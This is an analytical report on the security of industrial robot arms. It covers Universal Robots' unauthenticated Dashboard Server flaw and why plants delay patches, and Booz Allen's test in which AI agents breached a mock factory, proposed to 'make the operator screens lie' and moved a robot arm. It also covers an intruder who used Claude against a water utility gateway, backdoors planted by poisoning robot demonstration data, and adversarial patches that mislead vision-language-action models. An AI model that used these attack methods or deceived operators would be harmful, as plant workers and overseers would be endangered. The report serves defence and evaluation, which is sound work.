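Universal Robots has since become more open about flaws. It announced in *Teradyne Robotics underscores commitment to cybersecurity with CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) status* that it had joined the CVE programme to publish information on its own flaws directly, and in 2026 it thanked Claroty for the report. Alias Robotics cooperated with KUKA over flaws in KUKA's controller and left out the details of how to exploit them.

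### Who should check the commands

Universal Robots wrote in its 2026 advisory, "Security of your network is essential to security of your robot." Its product manager had defended the same view on the forum of Robotiq, a maker of robot grippers. He said that the arm is meant for a network of trusted devices, such as cameras and PLCs, and that its openness to them makes it easier to connect equipment. He added that someone with physical access could harm the robot anyway, for example with a hammer.

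The point about connecting equipment is fair, because an arm has to work with machines from many makers, some of which use old protocols that don't support logins. Requiring a login would have reduced the number of people able to exploit the 2026 flaw, but it would not have removed the flaw, which was a failure to check input.

The hammer comparison is weaker because a person with a hammer breaks one arm in plain view, while an intruder on the network can reach many arms and make changes too small to see, as the ABB experiment showed. The defence also depends on a well-kept network. Mens told SecurityWeek that these networks are often flat, with nothing separating one machine from another, so gaining initial access may not be hard. In an early survey by Alias Robotics, only 26% of robot users said they had invested in robot security, though Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues do not report how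 many people answered.

Universal Robots' *Cybersecurity Requirements* sets strict conditions for owners, including blocking incoming connections from neighbouring networks and keeping untrusted devices off the robot's own network. A plant that meets them is well defended against outsiders, but much less so against a technician's infected laptop, which the robot treats as trusted. The critics therefore have the better case, because if the arm accepts commands from anything on its network, every arm there is only as secure as the least secure device.

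Universal Robots has moved towards its critics' position. Its *Cybersecurity Threat Assessment* describes several independent layers of protection in PolyScope X, its newer software, so that breaking one does not open the whole system. Network services are off at delivery. But many owners still run PolyScope 5, and the 2026 advisory does not mention a new login for that version's Dashboard Server.

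### Why factory arms stay unpatched

Good figures on how long plants take to install robot updates are hard to find. TrendAI's summary of the ABB research attributes delays to long service lives, downtime and fear of new faults, but does not measure the delays. The history of the PolyScope flaw shows in more detail what an owner must weigh.

Universal Robots has owners install the update at the robot from a USB drive, so a plant that follows this procedure with fifty arms has to stop each one. Besides fixing the flaw, version 5.25.1 altered the force control and the way some newer arms make slow movements, and it let owners turn off a safety function that limits clamping by the wrist. Universal Robots' *Software Updates* warns that an update can change the robot's motions. A plant that welds or handles parts near people therefore has to test the job again, and possibly its safety too, before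 it restarts the line.

A bigger obstacle came with version 5.25.0, the release just before the repair. Some plants connect the arm to a safety PLC through PROFIsafe, a protocol for safety signals. Version 5.25.0 inverted the signals that the arm sends over this connection, so an active signal is now a 0 instead of a 1. A safety PLC that still followed the old convention would read the arm's state backwards. Universal Robots called this a breaking change for all existing PROFIsafe installations. These plants have to reprogram and check the connection when they update from a version before 5.25.0 to the repaired one, even though the flaw is in an unrelated network service.

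Universal Robots used to offer cautious owners an alternative, version 5.12, which it maintained as a stable baseline for long-term use. Support for that version ended on 31 December 2025, less than three months before the fix came out, and the company ruled out a successor in its *End of Support Notification* (2025). It expects to maintain PolyScope 5 at least until the end of 2027, a date that an arm bought in 2025 could easily outlast. It will then reconsider in light of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets duties to supply security updates.

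### The second computer

A learned policy usually runs on its own computer, as it did at Erlangen. Developers often connect that computer to the arm with the Robot Operating System 2 (ROS 2), free software that passes messages between the parts of a robot. One ROS 2 program might send camera images, another run the policy, and a third, the driver, pass the resulting movements to the arm.

ROS 2 can make each program prove its identity and can encrypt the messages between programs, but a standard installation leaves both features off. The owner has to create keys and permissions and turn the protection on. Until then, a program on any computer that can join the ROS 2 network may be able to read the camera images or send its own movement commands. Making protection optional shifts the burden of security to users. Mayoral-Vilches, who belonged to the group that started ROS 2, complains in his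 thesis that robot makers also do this (Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity*).

The ROS 2 driver for Universal Robots arms also uses the Dashboard Server. Through ROS's *Dashboard client*, another program can release the arm's brakes, powering it up if necessary, or close a safety message on the pendant. A cell that uses these functions has to keep the Dashboard Server on. Its owner can still set the arm's firewall to admit only the ROS 2 computer, which blocks an intruder's direct connection. But if ROS 2 is unprotected, the intruder can send the command to the driver, which will relay it from the admitted computer. Installing version 5.25.1 does not prevent this, because the Dashboard Server is supposed to release the brakes on request.

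## AI agents attack a test factory in 2026

The people who broke into the ABB and Universal Robots arms were specialists with time to study them. On 6 October 2026, the American consulting and defence company Booz Allen Hamilton published the results of a test of how much of this work AI agents can do. An AI agent is a language model that operates software tools, reads the results and chooses its next step. Booz Allen's agents attacked a mock factory and reached all eight goals the company had set. In the last test, one agent took over a robot arm and moved it.

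### The plant and the rules

The mock factory stands in an isolated laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*, it has hundreds of devices, including real industrial controllers, sensors, a motor drive and the robot arm. It also has a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system, the software that operators use to monitor and control a plant. The Greek technology site Infocom reports that the equipment came from several makers and that the network was divided into office, intermediate and production zones.

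Booz Allen used two advanced models from leading providers but would not name them, according to Infocom, which cites The Register. The operators told the models which ranges of network addresses they could work in, but gave them no source code, engineering documents or advanced guidance on industrial systems. Help Net Security writes that the models got only the address ranges, whereas Infocom also mentions general directions. The difference could matter, because even a hint about what kind of machine to look for would save a model some searching.

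The models worked out the steps of the attack, but they had to wait for a person's approval before exploiting a weakness or doing anything with a physical effect. They also had to flag risks to safety-critical equipment.

### Sixteen minutes, and a moving arm

In one run, a model went from breaching the plant's outer boundary to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. Help Net Security estimates that the work in such a run used to take several specialists working for days. Neither Help Net Security nor Infocom reports how long a human team needed in the same plant, so the speed-up is only a guess.

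The models also recovered from mistakes. In the SCADA test, one model altered the wrong version of the operators' display, which changed nothing in the control room. It then found the version in use and took over the operators' screens. It also discovered that a gateway, a computer that passes messages between parts of the network, already had logged-in connections to 14 devices, including every PLC the model had identified. Anyone who controlled that gateway could reach all 14 at once.

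The model wrote that it could send commands to the controllers and "make the operator screens lie" at the same time. The researchers who attacked the ABB arm had done something similar to its pendant. But *The Factory Is Still Running*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, rightly points out that the model had inferred this capability. The test did not show that false process readings would deceive a real operator.

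The robot arm was part of a separate test, so the 16 minutes do not include moving it. An agent found the arm's programming interface, gained administrator rights, mapped the protected zones and movement limits, and then moved the arm in a controlled way. According to Infocom, this took a few minutes. Neither account names the arm's maker or reports that the agent exceeded a limit or disabled a safety function. The test therefore showed that an agent can take control of an arm, but not that it can injure someone with one.

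The map of the limits would still help an attacker spoil products without triggering a stop. A learned policy would not have offered much protection either, because an intruder with administrator rights could probably disconnect the policy's computer and steer the arm directly.

### What slowed the agents

Firewalls, segmentation and security software on the computers delayed some actions, blocked others and flagged some of the unusual activity, but the models often switched to another method or found another route. One controller at first rejected a command to stop. In another run, a setting that allowed only local operation prevented a model from starting a motor remotely.

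To stop the attack within the 16 minutes, a person would have to see an alarm, decide that it was real and cut the connection. Slowing the agent to an hour would not help if nobody watched the network at night. The agents also became harder to spot when they used the machines' own protocols and connections that the plant already trusted, so Booz Allen recommends monitoring changes to the controllers themselves. In a robot cell, that would mean an alert whenever the program, calibration, speed limits or model file changes.

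The local-only setting is the more interesting defence for a robot cell, because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing the attack. An owner could require a person at the cell to restart the arm, load a new model or change a safety setting. But a learned policy that runs on a separate computer must constantly send movement commands to the arm, so the owner can't block all remote commands during production. The controller also has to enforce the setting, and Universal Robots' safety notice of March 2026 shows that this can fail.

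Booz Allen also recommends stricter network segmentation, less remote access and an end to default or reused passwords. It advises plants to keep tested backups of controller logic, settings and operator software, and to practise restoring them. For a robot cell that runs a learned policy, the backup would also need to include the model file and its settings.

### How much the test proves

Reaching eight goals out of eight is not the same as a success rate of 100%. It means that the models reached each goal at least once. Neither Help Net Security nor Infocom gives the number of runs or the share that failed, although the blocked motor start shows that some attempts did fail. Suppose an agent reaches a goal in only one attempt out of ten. The chance that it succeeds at least once in twenty attempts is

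1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

A company could then truthfully report that the agent had reached the goal. A 10% success rate should worry a plant's operators if an attacker can keep trying unnoticed, because the attacker will get in before long. If each failure sets off an alarm, the attacker probably won't get in.

The approval rule slowed the attack, a delay that a real attacker would not face. But the person at the keyboard may also have helped the attack by rejecting steps that would have crashed a device and ended it. Without a count of rejected steps, it's hard to say which effect was larger.

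Help Net Security reports that the AI mostly used the devices' own protocols and default passwords. Booz Allen built the plant and decided how well to protect it, but default passwords are a realistic choice, since Alias Robotics found them on robots in production. The test is good evidence about plants that have neglected their passwords and weaker evidence about others.

Booz Allen also has a commercial interest in an alarming result, because it sells security for industrial networks. It uses its laboratories to demonstrate attacks and try out defences. ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen* describes Guile, a product that lures attacking agents away from real systems and towards decoys. The company introduced it in September 2026 alongside a report on AI attackers. Booz Allen says that coordinated measures against AI attackers cut their success by more than 95% in its own testing. The company chose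 the plant and the goals for the October test, and no outside group has repeated the work. Booz Allen calls the findings preliminary.

Constantin (2026), in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*, reports that only Anthropic's Claude Mythos finished a break-in to a live network in an earlier test, until a cheap harness closed the gap between the models. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools and keeps track of its work. The October result may therefore owe as much to Booz Allen's harness as to the two models. This also means that someone attacking a factory may not need the best model.

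### Forescout's slower attack on a PLC

Forescout, another network security company, achieved a more modest result in 2026. Its researchers used AI to adapt an existing attack on one WAGO PLC to work on another WAGO model. The AI was Claude, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and the attack exploited a flaw from 2021. The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes and cost $535.74 in AI fees, not counting the researchers' time.

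The attack worked, but the researchers had to help the model when it got stuck, correct its false leads and supply details of the PLC's machine code. When they tried to extend the attack into lasting remote control, they left the PLC unusable. Forescout concludes that AI cannot yet adapt such attacks without significant human help. This conclusion is more credible because Forescout, as a security company, would gain from a more alarming one.

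The two tests don't contradict each other, because they involved different kinds of work. In Chantilly, most agents sent devices ordinary commands, which the devices accepted with little or no checking. Forescout's attack had to make a small computer run the attacker's code, and a slight error in doing so can crash the whole device. A robot that requires a login and checks its input pushes an attacker towards this second, slower kind of attack. PolyScope 5's Dashboard Server allowed the easier kind because it accepted commands from anyone who could reach it.

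### Attacks on real machinery

The security company Kaspersky reviewed roughly forty attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how*. Most involved phishing, ransomware or hidden remote access to computers, and only a handful reached the machinery. Kaspersky's researchers describe many recent attempts to attack industrial automation as "timid, lazy, or clumsy".

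One successful attack hit an Israeli food producer. An intruder took valves in its refrigeration system out of automatic control, and liquid carbon dioxide flooded the compressors and destroyed them. The intruder also locked the operators out by changing the password on the central controller. The replacement compressors did not match the originals, so engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. Profero, the company that handled the response, blames a group directed by the Iranian state.

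Sending a command to a valve is easy, but the attacker also had to know which valve positions would send liquid into a compressor, and that the liquid would destroy it. Kaspersky argues that most attackers lack this process knowledge, an understanding of what the machinery does and how it fails. Malware called ZionSiphon is an example. Its makers aimed it at Israeli water and desalination plants, but an error in its check for a target makes it delete itself. Even without that error, its function for raising chlorine and pressure only adds text to a file.

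Attackers with deep knowledge exist but are rare. Researchers recently uncovered fast16, a sabotage program whose core dates from 2005, five years before Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. Fast16 distorts the results of engineering simulations, and some of its triggers fit only calculations for nuclear weapons. Engineers who used the simulation software saw wrong answers and no sign of a fault.

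Attacks that need less expertise can still disrupt a plant. Since at least March 2026, a group that US agencies believe has links to Iran has tampered with PLCs in government facilities, water systems and the energy sector. The PLCs were open to the internet and accepted connections from the maker's configuration software, so the group did not need to exploit a flaw in them. The FBI found that the intruders had manipulated the data on operators' screens, which the model in Chantilly had proposed but not done.

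Help Net Security reports that attackers caused pressure loss and flooding at water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states over roughly the six months to October 2026. They also put a British gas-turbine plant out of action for four days. Smart Industry's *U.S. agencies report cybercriminals used AI-generated code to crack Siemens PLCs* describes break-ins in late July that disrupted utilities in more than 30 Minnesota communities. Kaspersky's finding that attacks were rare and clumsy covers a quarter that ended in June, so it may already be out of date for American water systems.

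Nobody has publicly attributed the flooding or the turbine stoppage to AI. But CISA and the FBI warned in August of a campaign against Siemens S7 controllers in which attackers used AI (Jones, 2026, *AI-backed campaign targeting vulnerable Siemens S7 devices, CISA and FBI warn*). The attackers disguised their scripts as legitimate software.

None of the attacks in these accounts involves a production robot. The nearest case remains the KUKA controller that the Milan researchers found infected with malware that did not target robots. The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that no such attack has happened, because a company has little reason to publicise one and may mistake a small deviation in an arm's path for wear. Robots are also less exposed than many PLCs. Universal Robots, for example, ships its arms with their network ports closed.

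### Can AI supply the missing knowledge?

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an intruder broke into nine Mexican government bodies and used Claude and GPT-4.1 for much of the technical work. The security company Dragos examined the break-in at Monterrey's water utility. The intruder was looking for data to steal, but Claude picked out the gateway to the industrial network as a valuable target. The intruder told Claude to attack the gateway, and it tried to guess the password. The utility had chosen its passwords well, and the attempt failed. Dragos found no evidence that the intruder saw what was behind the gateway.

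Help Net Security goes too far in concluding that a model which can recognise an industrial gateway and explain its importance supplies what attackers have lacked. Recognising a gateway takes knowledge of networks, but the intruder at the food plant needed knowledge of refrigeration.

The protective relay in Chantilly, a device that trips a circuit breaker when it detects an electrical fault, is better evidence. Without any engineering documents, a model identified the relay as safety-critical and worked out how it might gain control of it. Language models have also trained on a great deal of engineering text, and the ways compressors fail are well known. Process knowledge is therefore probably becoming a weaker barrier, although AI was not shown to have supplied the engineering behind physical damage in any of these cases. Kaspersky expects industrial companies to speed this up by asking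 public models about problems at their plants, but that depends on whether the providers train on those conversations.

Misdirecting a robot cell often takes less knowledge than wrecking a refrigeration plant. An attacker can stop an arm without understanding its job. Swapping the grey and black containers requires knowing what the cell sorts, but if the cell uses a VLA, the attacker can read this in its plain-language instruction. Weakening a weld unnoticed is much harder, because the attacker has to know which seam matters, how far to shift it and what the inspectors measure.

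Even an intruder who changes nothing can leave a manufacturer with goods it can't sell. An article in Eurasia Review describes a hypothetical plant where the machines run normally but someone has gained access to the system that controls them, so nobody can show which parts were made correctly. It recommends that manufacturers keep independent measurements of production and agree in advance with customers on how to quarantine suspect batches. In a robot cell, those measurements would have to come from outside the robot controller.

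## Tampered training data on FANUC and xArm robots

Zhang and colleagues tested a training-data attack on two commercial robot arms, a FANUC LR Mate 200iD and an xArm 6, and presented the results in 2026 at a workshop of the robotics conference IROS. They altered five of the recordings that taught the arms their task. The arms still worked normally, but when a certain everyday object was in view, they usually dropped a part while lifting it.

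### How a robot learns from recordings

During a demonstration, a computer stores the camera images, the joint positions and the movements that the person commands. Researchers call it behaviour cloning when a model learns to reproduce those movements. Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *State Backdoor*, write the quantity that training tries to reduce, the loss, as

loss = − average of log p(*a* | *I*, *T*, *s*)

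Here *I* is the image, *T* the written instruction if there is one, *s* the position of the arm, *a* the movement in the recording, and p the probability that the model gives to that movement. The loss is zero if the model gives every recorded movement a probability of 1, and it rises as those probabilities fall. The formula does not measure whether the movement was good, so a recording in which the arm drops a screw counts as much as one in which it delivers the screw.

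*AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) shows that if someone has altered part of the training data, the loss splits into one term for the clean recordings and one for the altered ones. The model then learns two tasks at once, which would conflict if the images looked alike, so the attacker adds a trigger to the altered recordings to distinguish them from the clean ones.

A small calculation shows why the model comes to use the trigger. Suppose the arm has just lifted a black screw. In 45 recordings the gripper stays shut at this point, and in five, which also show the trigger, it opens. The best a model can do while ignoring the trigger is to give "open" a probability of 10%. Its average loss is then

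−0.9 × ln 0.9 − 0.1 × ln 0.1 ≈ 0.33

A model that takes the trigger into account can bring this close to zero, so training pushes the model to notice it. The 45 normal cases lose nothing, which is why normal work survives. If only 1% of the recordings contained the trigger, ignoring it would cost about 0.06, so the push would be weaker. (Some policies use the distance between the predicted and the recorded movement instead of a probability, but the same reasoning applies.)

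### Five altered recordings

Zhang and colleagues used two tasks: the screw sorting described earlier and one they call machinery boxing, in which the arm collects items from a table and places them on a tray according to their colours. The five altered recordings made up a tenth of the data, which implies a full set of 50 recordings. The researchers changed only one stretch of the movement in each altered recording. The triggers were common workshop objects lying away from the parts that the arm had to handle.

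Each arm ran each task ten times without the trigger and ten times with it. All the runs used the tampered policy, which took camera images but no instructions.

| Task | Arm | Normal task completed, no trigger | Attack worked, trigger in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour sorting | FANUC | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Colour sorting | xArm | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Machinery boxing | FANUC | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
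| Machinery boxing | xArm | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

In the sorting task, the arm gripped a black screw, began to lift it and let go. In the boxing task, it did the same with a piece of blue solder wire. The paper's summary of the tasks describes the attacks as sending parts to the wrong place, but its pictures show the arm dropping them.

Ten runs don't pin down a success rate very well. For 9 out of 10, the lower end of an exact 95% interval is the rate *p* at which nine or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time:

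10*p*⁹(1 − *p*) + *p*¹⁰ = 0.025, which gives *p* ≈ 0.56

The upper end is about 99.7%, so the FANUC attack on the sorting task might work anywhere from slightly more than half the time to nearly always. Pooling all four cells gives 36 successes in 40 runs and an interval of roughly 76% to 97%, if the true rate is similar in each cell. That is enough to show that the attack works on real arms.

The claim that tampering leaves normal performance undamaged is less well supported. Zhang and colleagues report no runs of a policy trained only on clean recordings, so the tampered FANUC policy's 8 successes in 10 normal runs have no baseline. An untampered policy might have succeeded in all 10. Still, a plant that saw 37 successes in 40 normal runs would have little reason to suspect tampering.

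### Is a tenth of the data a "minute fraction"?

Zhang and colleagues write that they poisoned only a "minute fraction" of the demonstration primitives, the separate movements that make up a recording. They poisoned one in ten recordings, which is not a minute fraction. The share of movements was smaller, but they don't say how many movements a recording contains.

Other teams have altered a smaller share of the training data. Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, added three altered recordings to 320 clean ones and disabled a real robot arm. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) replaced five of 500 simulated recordings. Across the three studies, the attempted attacks used three to five altered recordings in sets that ranged from 50 to 500. The number of altered recordings may matter more than their share, and Bühler and Schutera cite earlier work that found something like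 this for language models. But the three studies used different models and tasks, and nobody has run a controlled comparison for robots.

Whether an attack needs a fixed share of the data or only a fixed number of recordings makes a big difference for shared datasets. LeRobot, an open-source robotics project, had a community collection of about 22,900 recordings in 481 datasets. If an attack needs 1% of the data, Bühler and Schutera estimate that someone would have to contribute about 230 altered recordings. If a handful is enough at any scale, carelessly accepting data from one contributor could let an attack succeed.

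### A permitted movement with the wrong result

Zhang and colleagues kept the altered movement within the controllers' joint, speed and force limits, since a controller might otherwise have clipped, rejected or stopped it. The arm moved smoothly and opened its gripper as it does in every normal cycle, but earlier and not over a container. A limit check does not test which part the arm is holding or where that part belongs, so it would not flag the early release.

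The same gap would let through errors worse than a dropped screw, which stays on the table where someone can find it. Zhang and colleagues mention a battery inserted with its poles reversed, though they didn't test this.

The researchers conclude that the triggers caused these failures "while bypassing conventional dynamic safety filters", but they report no test of a safety filter, which is software that corrects or blocks unsafe movements before the arm makes them. They did show that two commercial arms carried out the wrong movement. The argument that a filter checking only physical limits would also accept this movement is convincing, because it follows from how such filters work. Their case is weaker against monitors that learn what normal operation looks like and raise an alarm at anything unfamiliar. They argue that a common object can pass as normal, but such a monitor might notice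 an object that had never been on that table, and only an experiment could settle this.

### Retraining and masking

Zhang and colleagues tried two defences on the sorting task, with five triggered runs for each setting. The first was fine-tuning, which meant continuing to train the tampered policy on clean recordings. They tested three settings labelled 2%, 4% and 8%, presumably the amount of clean data, and the attack still worked in four, four and three of the five runs respectively. The arm did not complete the sorting task in any of the 15 runs, even when fine-tuning prevented the mistake the attacker had planned.

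The loss formula suggests that further training on clean recordings does little to change what the tampered policy does when the trigger appears. Those recordings don't contain the trigger, and the policy already handles them well.

The second defence cleaned the camera images and left the policy unchanged. The software uses trusted recordings to learn which parts of the image matter for the task, such as the screws and containers. In the rest of the image, it masks spots that receive unusual attention from the policy before the image reaches the policy. With this defence on, the attack worked in one run out of five, and the arm completed the task in all five. The paper does not explain why these counts add up to six. The arm may have dropped a screw in one run and still finished, or the counts may come from different runs.

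Although masking restored the task 5 out of 5 times, it might do so only about half the time. The lower end of the 95% interval is about 48%, the rate at which five straight successes would happen 2.5% of the time (*p*⁵ = 0.025). Masking is still clearly better than retraining on this measure, because if the two defences were equally good, a split of five successes against none would occur by chance about once in 126 experiments. The difference in attacks, one against four, is much less certain, because a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in five.

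Masking takes computing time, so the researchers also counted how many task cycles the arm completed in ten minutes. With a powerful RTX 4090 graphics card, it completed 31 cycles without the defence and 32 with it. With a Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer that would fit inside a robot cell, it completed 32 without and 29 with. Zhang and colleagues call the slowdown negligible. That is true for the RTX 4090, where the protected arm finished one cycle ahead, a difference too small to mean much. On the Jetson, the arm completed 9% fewer cycles with the defence. Over an eight-hour shift, that would be a loss of 144 cycles out of 1,536, enough to matter to a production manager. However, a single ten-minute run per setting can't show whether the loss is real.

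The paper acknowledges two gaps. First, the defence assumes that the trigger is in the background, so an attacker could evade it by putting the trigger on a workpiece or the robot's arm. The paper predicts that such triggers would be less reliable, because the moving arm would often hide them, and suggests using depth measurements to spot odd surfaces. Second, a VLA can learn to misbehave when a particular phrase appears in its instruction, and masking the image does not prevent this.

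### Backdoors in vision-language-action models

Most research on backdoors in VLAs has been done in simulation, where the attacks look very strong. *BadVLA* (2025) assumes that a company outsources training to a dishonest provider. On LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tabletop tasks, the attack succeeded 96% to 98% of the time on average, depending on the trigger. Without the trigger, the model's success rate stayed within about five percentage points of the untampered model's. The same experiments suggest that cruder tampering is easy to notice, because simply adding images with the trigger and random movements to the training data left the robot unable to do any of its tasks.

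A buyer usually retrains a VLA on its own recordings, as the Siemens engineers at Erlangen did with Pi0.5. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, found that this step removed much of the BadVLA backdoor and cut its success in simulation to 31.7%. The retraining in the FANUC and xArm study may have been too light to do the same. Zhou and colleagues also compared models before and after retraining and found that the parts that process images and language change 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that produce movements. They built a backdoor into these stable parts, and after retraining on clean data it still succeeded 95.3% of the time in simulation, or 85.9% with Pi0.5 as the base model. Retraining is therefore not a reliable way to clean a model from an untrusted supplier, though nobody has reported a backdoor in the Pi0.5 that its maker distributes.

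On a real Franka arm, the figure was 79.8%, which sounds more impressive than it is. Their score measures how far the trigger lowers the success rate, relative to a clean model. In a task where the robot had to put an object into a box, the tampered model succeeded 18% of the time without the trigger and 2% with it. The clean model managed 18% in both cases, so the score is

(1 − 2/18) × (18/18) ≈ 89%

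A robot that fails four-fifths of its normal attempts is useless to a factory, and it is hard to tell from such figures how the trigger would affect a robot that works reliably.

Guo and colleagues avoided this problem by using better robots. They trained five models on five tasks with a small SO-101 arm, altering 10% of the recordings, and the tampered models completed between 79% and 97% of their normal runs. The trigger was a particular starting position of the arm rather than an object, and from that position the arm failed in 90% to 98% of runs. That figure includes some runs that would have failed anyway, because the score counts any failure as a success for the attacker. The attack requires someone who can set the arm's starting position, such as a maintenance technician. Masking the background would not stop it, because the camera image contains nothing to mask. When the images were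 compressed, a common defence, the attack still worked 86% of the time.

In Bühler and Schutera's study, also on an SO-101 arm, the trigger was a word in the instruction. The arm had to put a Lego brick on a black square. With three altered recordings in the training data, it failed in all 90 runs that included the word and went to a fixed position instead. Without the word, it succeeded about half the time whether or not the data contained altered recordings. With a single altered recording, success with the word present fell to 6.7%. Bühler and Schutera compare this with the 50% success rate of normal runs, which exaggerates the recording's effect, because the unfamiliar word alone reduced the untampered model's success to 27.8%.

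All these attacks make the robot fail. An attacker may instead want it to do a different task well, which is harder to achieve. Li and colleagues trained VLAs to carry out a pick-and-place task chosen by the attacker whenever a trigger object was in view and a trigger phrase was in the instruction. With 4% of the data altered, this worked in 58.4% of simulated runs on average. On a real Franka arm it worked in 50% of runs, compared with 60% for normal tasks. In a demonstration of the same kind of attack in *TMT* (2026), a real robot told to put a carrot in a pot picked up a knife when an eggplant was also on the table.

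Li and colleagues also repeated an older attack that makes the gripper open, much like the dropped screws. It worked 94% of the time in simulation but only 20% of the time when they used the same model on the real arm, so simulated figures are a poor guide to the risk in a plant. The 36 successes in 40 runs on the FANUC and xArm are more worrying because they happened on physical robots, although that policy was narrower and learned from a higher share of altered recordings.

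Defences for VLAs have the reverse problem, since the best results come from simulation. *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) monitors signals inside the model for a departure from clean runs. If it finds one, it looks for a small area of the image whose removal brings the signals back to normal, and fills it in. On LIBERO this cut the BadVLA attack's average success from 100% to 7% and lowered normal performance by about a percentage point at most. Unlike the masking on the industrial arms, it can look for the trigger anywhere in the image, but recovery isn't guaranteed if the trigger is part of an object the robot must handle. Li and colleagues tried simpler measures with less success. Adding a protective sentence to the instruction stopped every attack but also every normal task.

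### Checks before the robot arrives

A person who watched the altered recordings from the FANUC and xArm study would have seen the arm drop a part. The Erlangen team's quality review would probably have removed such recordings without anyone suspecting an attack. Bühler and Schutera's altered recordings would have been even easier to catch, because the picture never moved. Reviewing the data works against the attacks for which there is good evidence on real arms, as long as the buyer has the data.

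Some tampering would get past the reviewer. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) considers an attacker who adds a trigger to the images but leaves the recorded movements correct. *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (2026) describes a supplier whose recordings look safe and would train a safe robot if the buyer used them directly. The harm appears only when the buyer uses them to generate more training data with a world model, which predicts how a scene will change. The reviewer would have to check the generated recordings too.

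If the buyer can't see the data, the next best thing is a record of where it came from. A digital signature on a model shows who published the file and that nobody has changed it since. *Sentry* (2025) applies signatures to datasets as well as models. Its attestations, which are signed statements about a file, include the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. Signing is not yet routine. At an industry meeting described in *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025), one participant said that verifying that a downloaded model comes from its stated publisher is an open problem.

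A signature on the model, like a matching file, doesn't show how the model was trained. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) recommends publishing the hashes of the training datasets, before training starts, in a log that people can add to but not edit. The supplier then can't quietly change its account of the data. A poisoned dataset also gets a valid hash, but if somebody later discovers a bad contribution, plants can look up whether their model was trained on it.

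Guo and colleagues propose that the owner of a dataset plant a harmless backdoor in it as a mark, then later test whether a model learned from that data. In their trials, the test picked out the right mark 97.3% of the time. A factory would need to choose the mark carefully, because one that changes how an arm moves is itself a hazard.

Acceptance tests are the last chance to catch a backdoor before production, but *StepTrigger* (2026), a study of walking robots, notes that a backdoored model can pass standard validation. The tampered policies on the FANUC and xArm would have met the Erlangen team's 70% threshold in all four cells of the table. A better test would also vary conditions the designers assume don't matter, such as nearby objects, the arm's starting position and the wording of the instruction. It would have a fair chance of finding a trigger that is a common workshop object, but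 almost no chance of finding one that is an unusual word.

A plant can also crop the background out of both the training recordings and the live image, so that an object at the edge of the table can't act as a trigger. None of these studies tested cropping, but it needs no extra computer and would lose no cycles.

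## Objects and instructions that mislead a robot's model

Unlike a backdoor trigger, which works only on a model that someone has tampered with, certain objects, text or altered instructions can mislead an intact model. Researchers have mostly tested these attacks in simulation and on household objects.

### What the attacker is looking for

A learned policy is a function, π, that turns an image *I* and an instruction *T* into a movement *a*:

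*a* = π(*I*, *T*)

An attacker who can leave something in view replaces *I* with *I′*, the same scene with a pattern in it. The pattern has to stay within some limit, usually a printed square of a certain size. To make the robot fail, the attacker chooses the pattern that

makes the average distance between π(*I′*, *T*) and π(*I*, *T*) as large as possible.

To steer the robot, the attacker first picks a movement *a*\* and then chooses the pattern that

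makes the average distance between π(*I′*, *T*) and *a*\* as small as possible.

The average covers many images because the view changes as the arm moves, and one printed pattern has to work throughout the movement. An attacker who targets the instruction changes the text *T* and leaves the image *I* unaltered.

A designed pattern can affect a robot's motion more than an ordinary object of the same size. For a simplified example, suppose a joint's speed were the sum of all pixel values, each multiplied by +0.001 or −0.001. In a 42 by 42 pixel square of arbitrary light (+1) and dark (−1) dots, the contributions partly cancel, and the total is typically about √1,764 × 0.001 ≈ 0.04. If the dots match the signs of the multipliers, the total is 1,764 × 0.001 ≈ 1.76, which is 42 times as much. Real policies are not simple sums, but they can be exploited in the same way.

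Making a robot do a different job is harder than making it fail at its own. Nearly any wrong movement spoils a task, but a different job takes a long series of correct movements, and a printed pattern can't change as the job goes on.

### Making the robot fail

*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker with a limited view of the robot's run. The attacker watches the first 10 to 40 camera frames, along with the arm's positions and movements, and must then choose one adversarial patch for the rest of the run. The attacker can't change the model or command the arm, but does know some of the model's internal signals, such as which parts of the image it weighs most heavily. Someone with a downloaded copy of the same model would have these signals, but a passing visitor would not.

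The team attacked two vision-language-action models (VLAs), OpenVLA and Hume, on LIBERO's simulated tabletop tasks. When the attack used 30 frames, OpenVLA failed in 81% of runs on average and Hume in 84%. With only 10 frames, OpenVLA's failure rate dropped to 59%.

These percentages include runs that would have failed anyway, and the paper gives no failure rate without the patch. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenVLA failed 23.5% of LIBERO runs without a patch. That figure can't simply be subtracted, because the two teams must have tested under different conditions. On the longest tasks, Han and Yao's team measured a 46% failure rate without a patch, while one of the weaker attacks in the other team's comparison reached only 12%.

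The evidence from a real arm is clearer. Wang and colleagues printed an 18 cm square, mounted it facing the overhead camera of a ROKAE arm, and ran each task 50 times with it and 50 times without. Success fell from 72% to 12% at putting a bottle into a pot, and from 58% to 8% at moving a toy tiger from one bowl to another. They report no runs with a harmless print of the same size, so some of the fall may come from having any unfamiliar square on the table. Han and colleagues found in simulation that an ordinary picture raised OpenVLA's failures from 23.5% to 39.5%. Still, such an effect seems unlikely to explain drops of 60 and 50 points.

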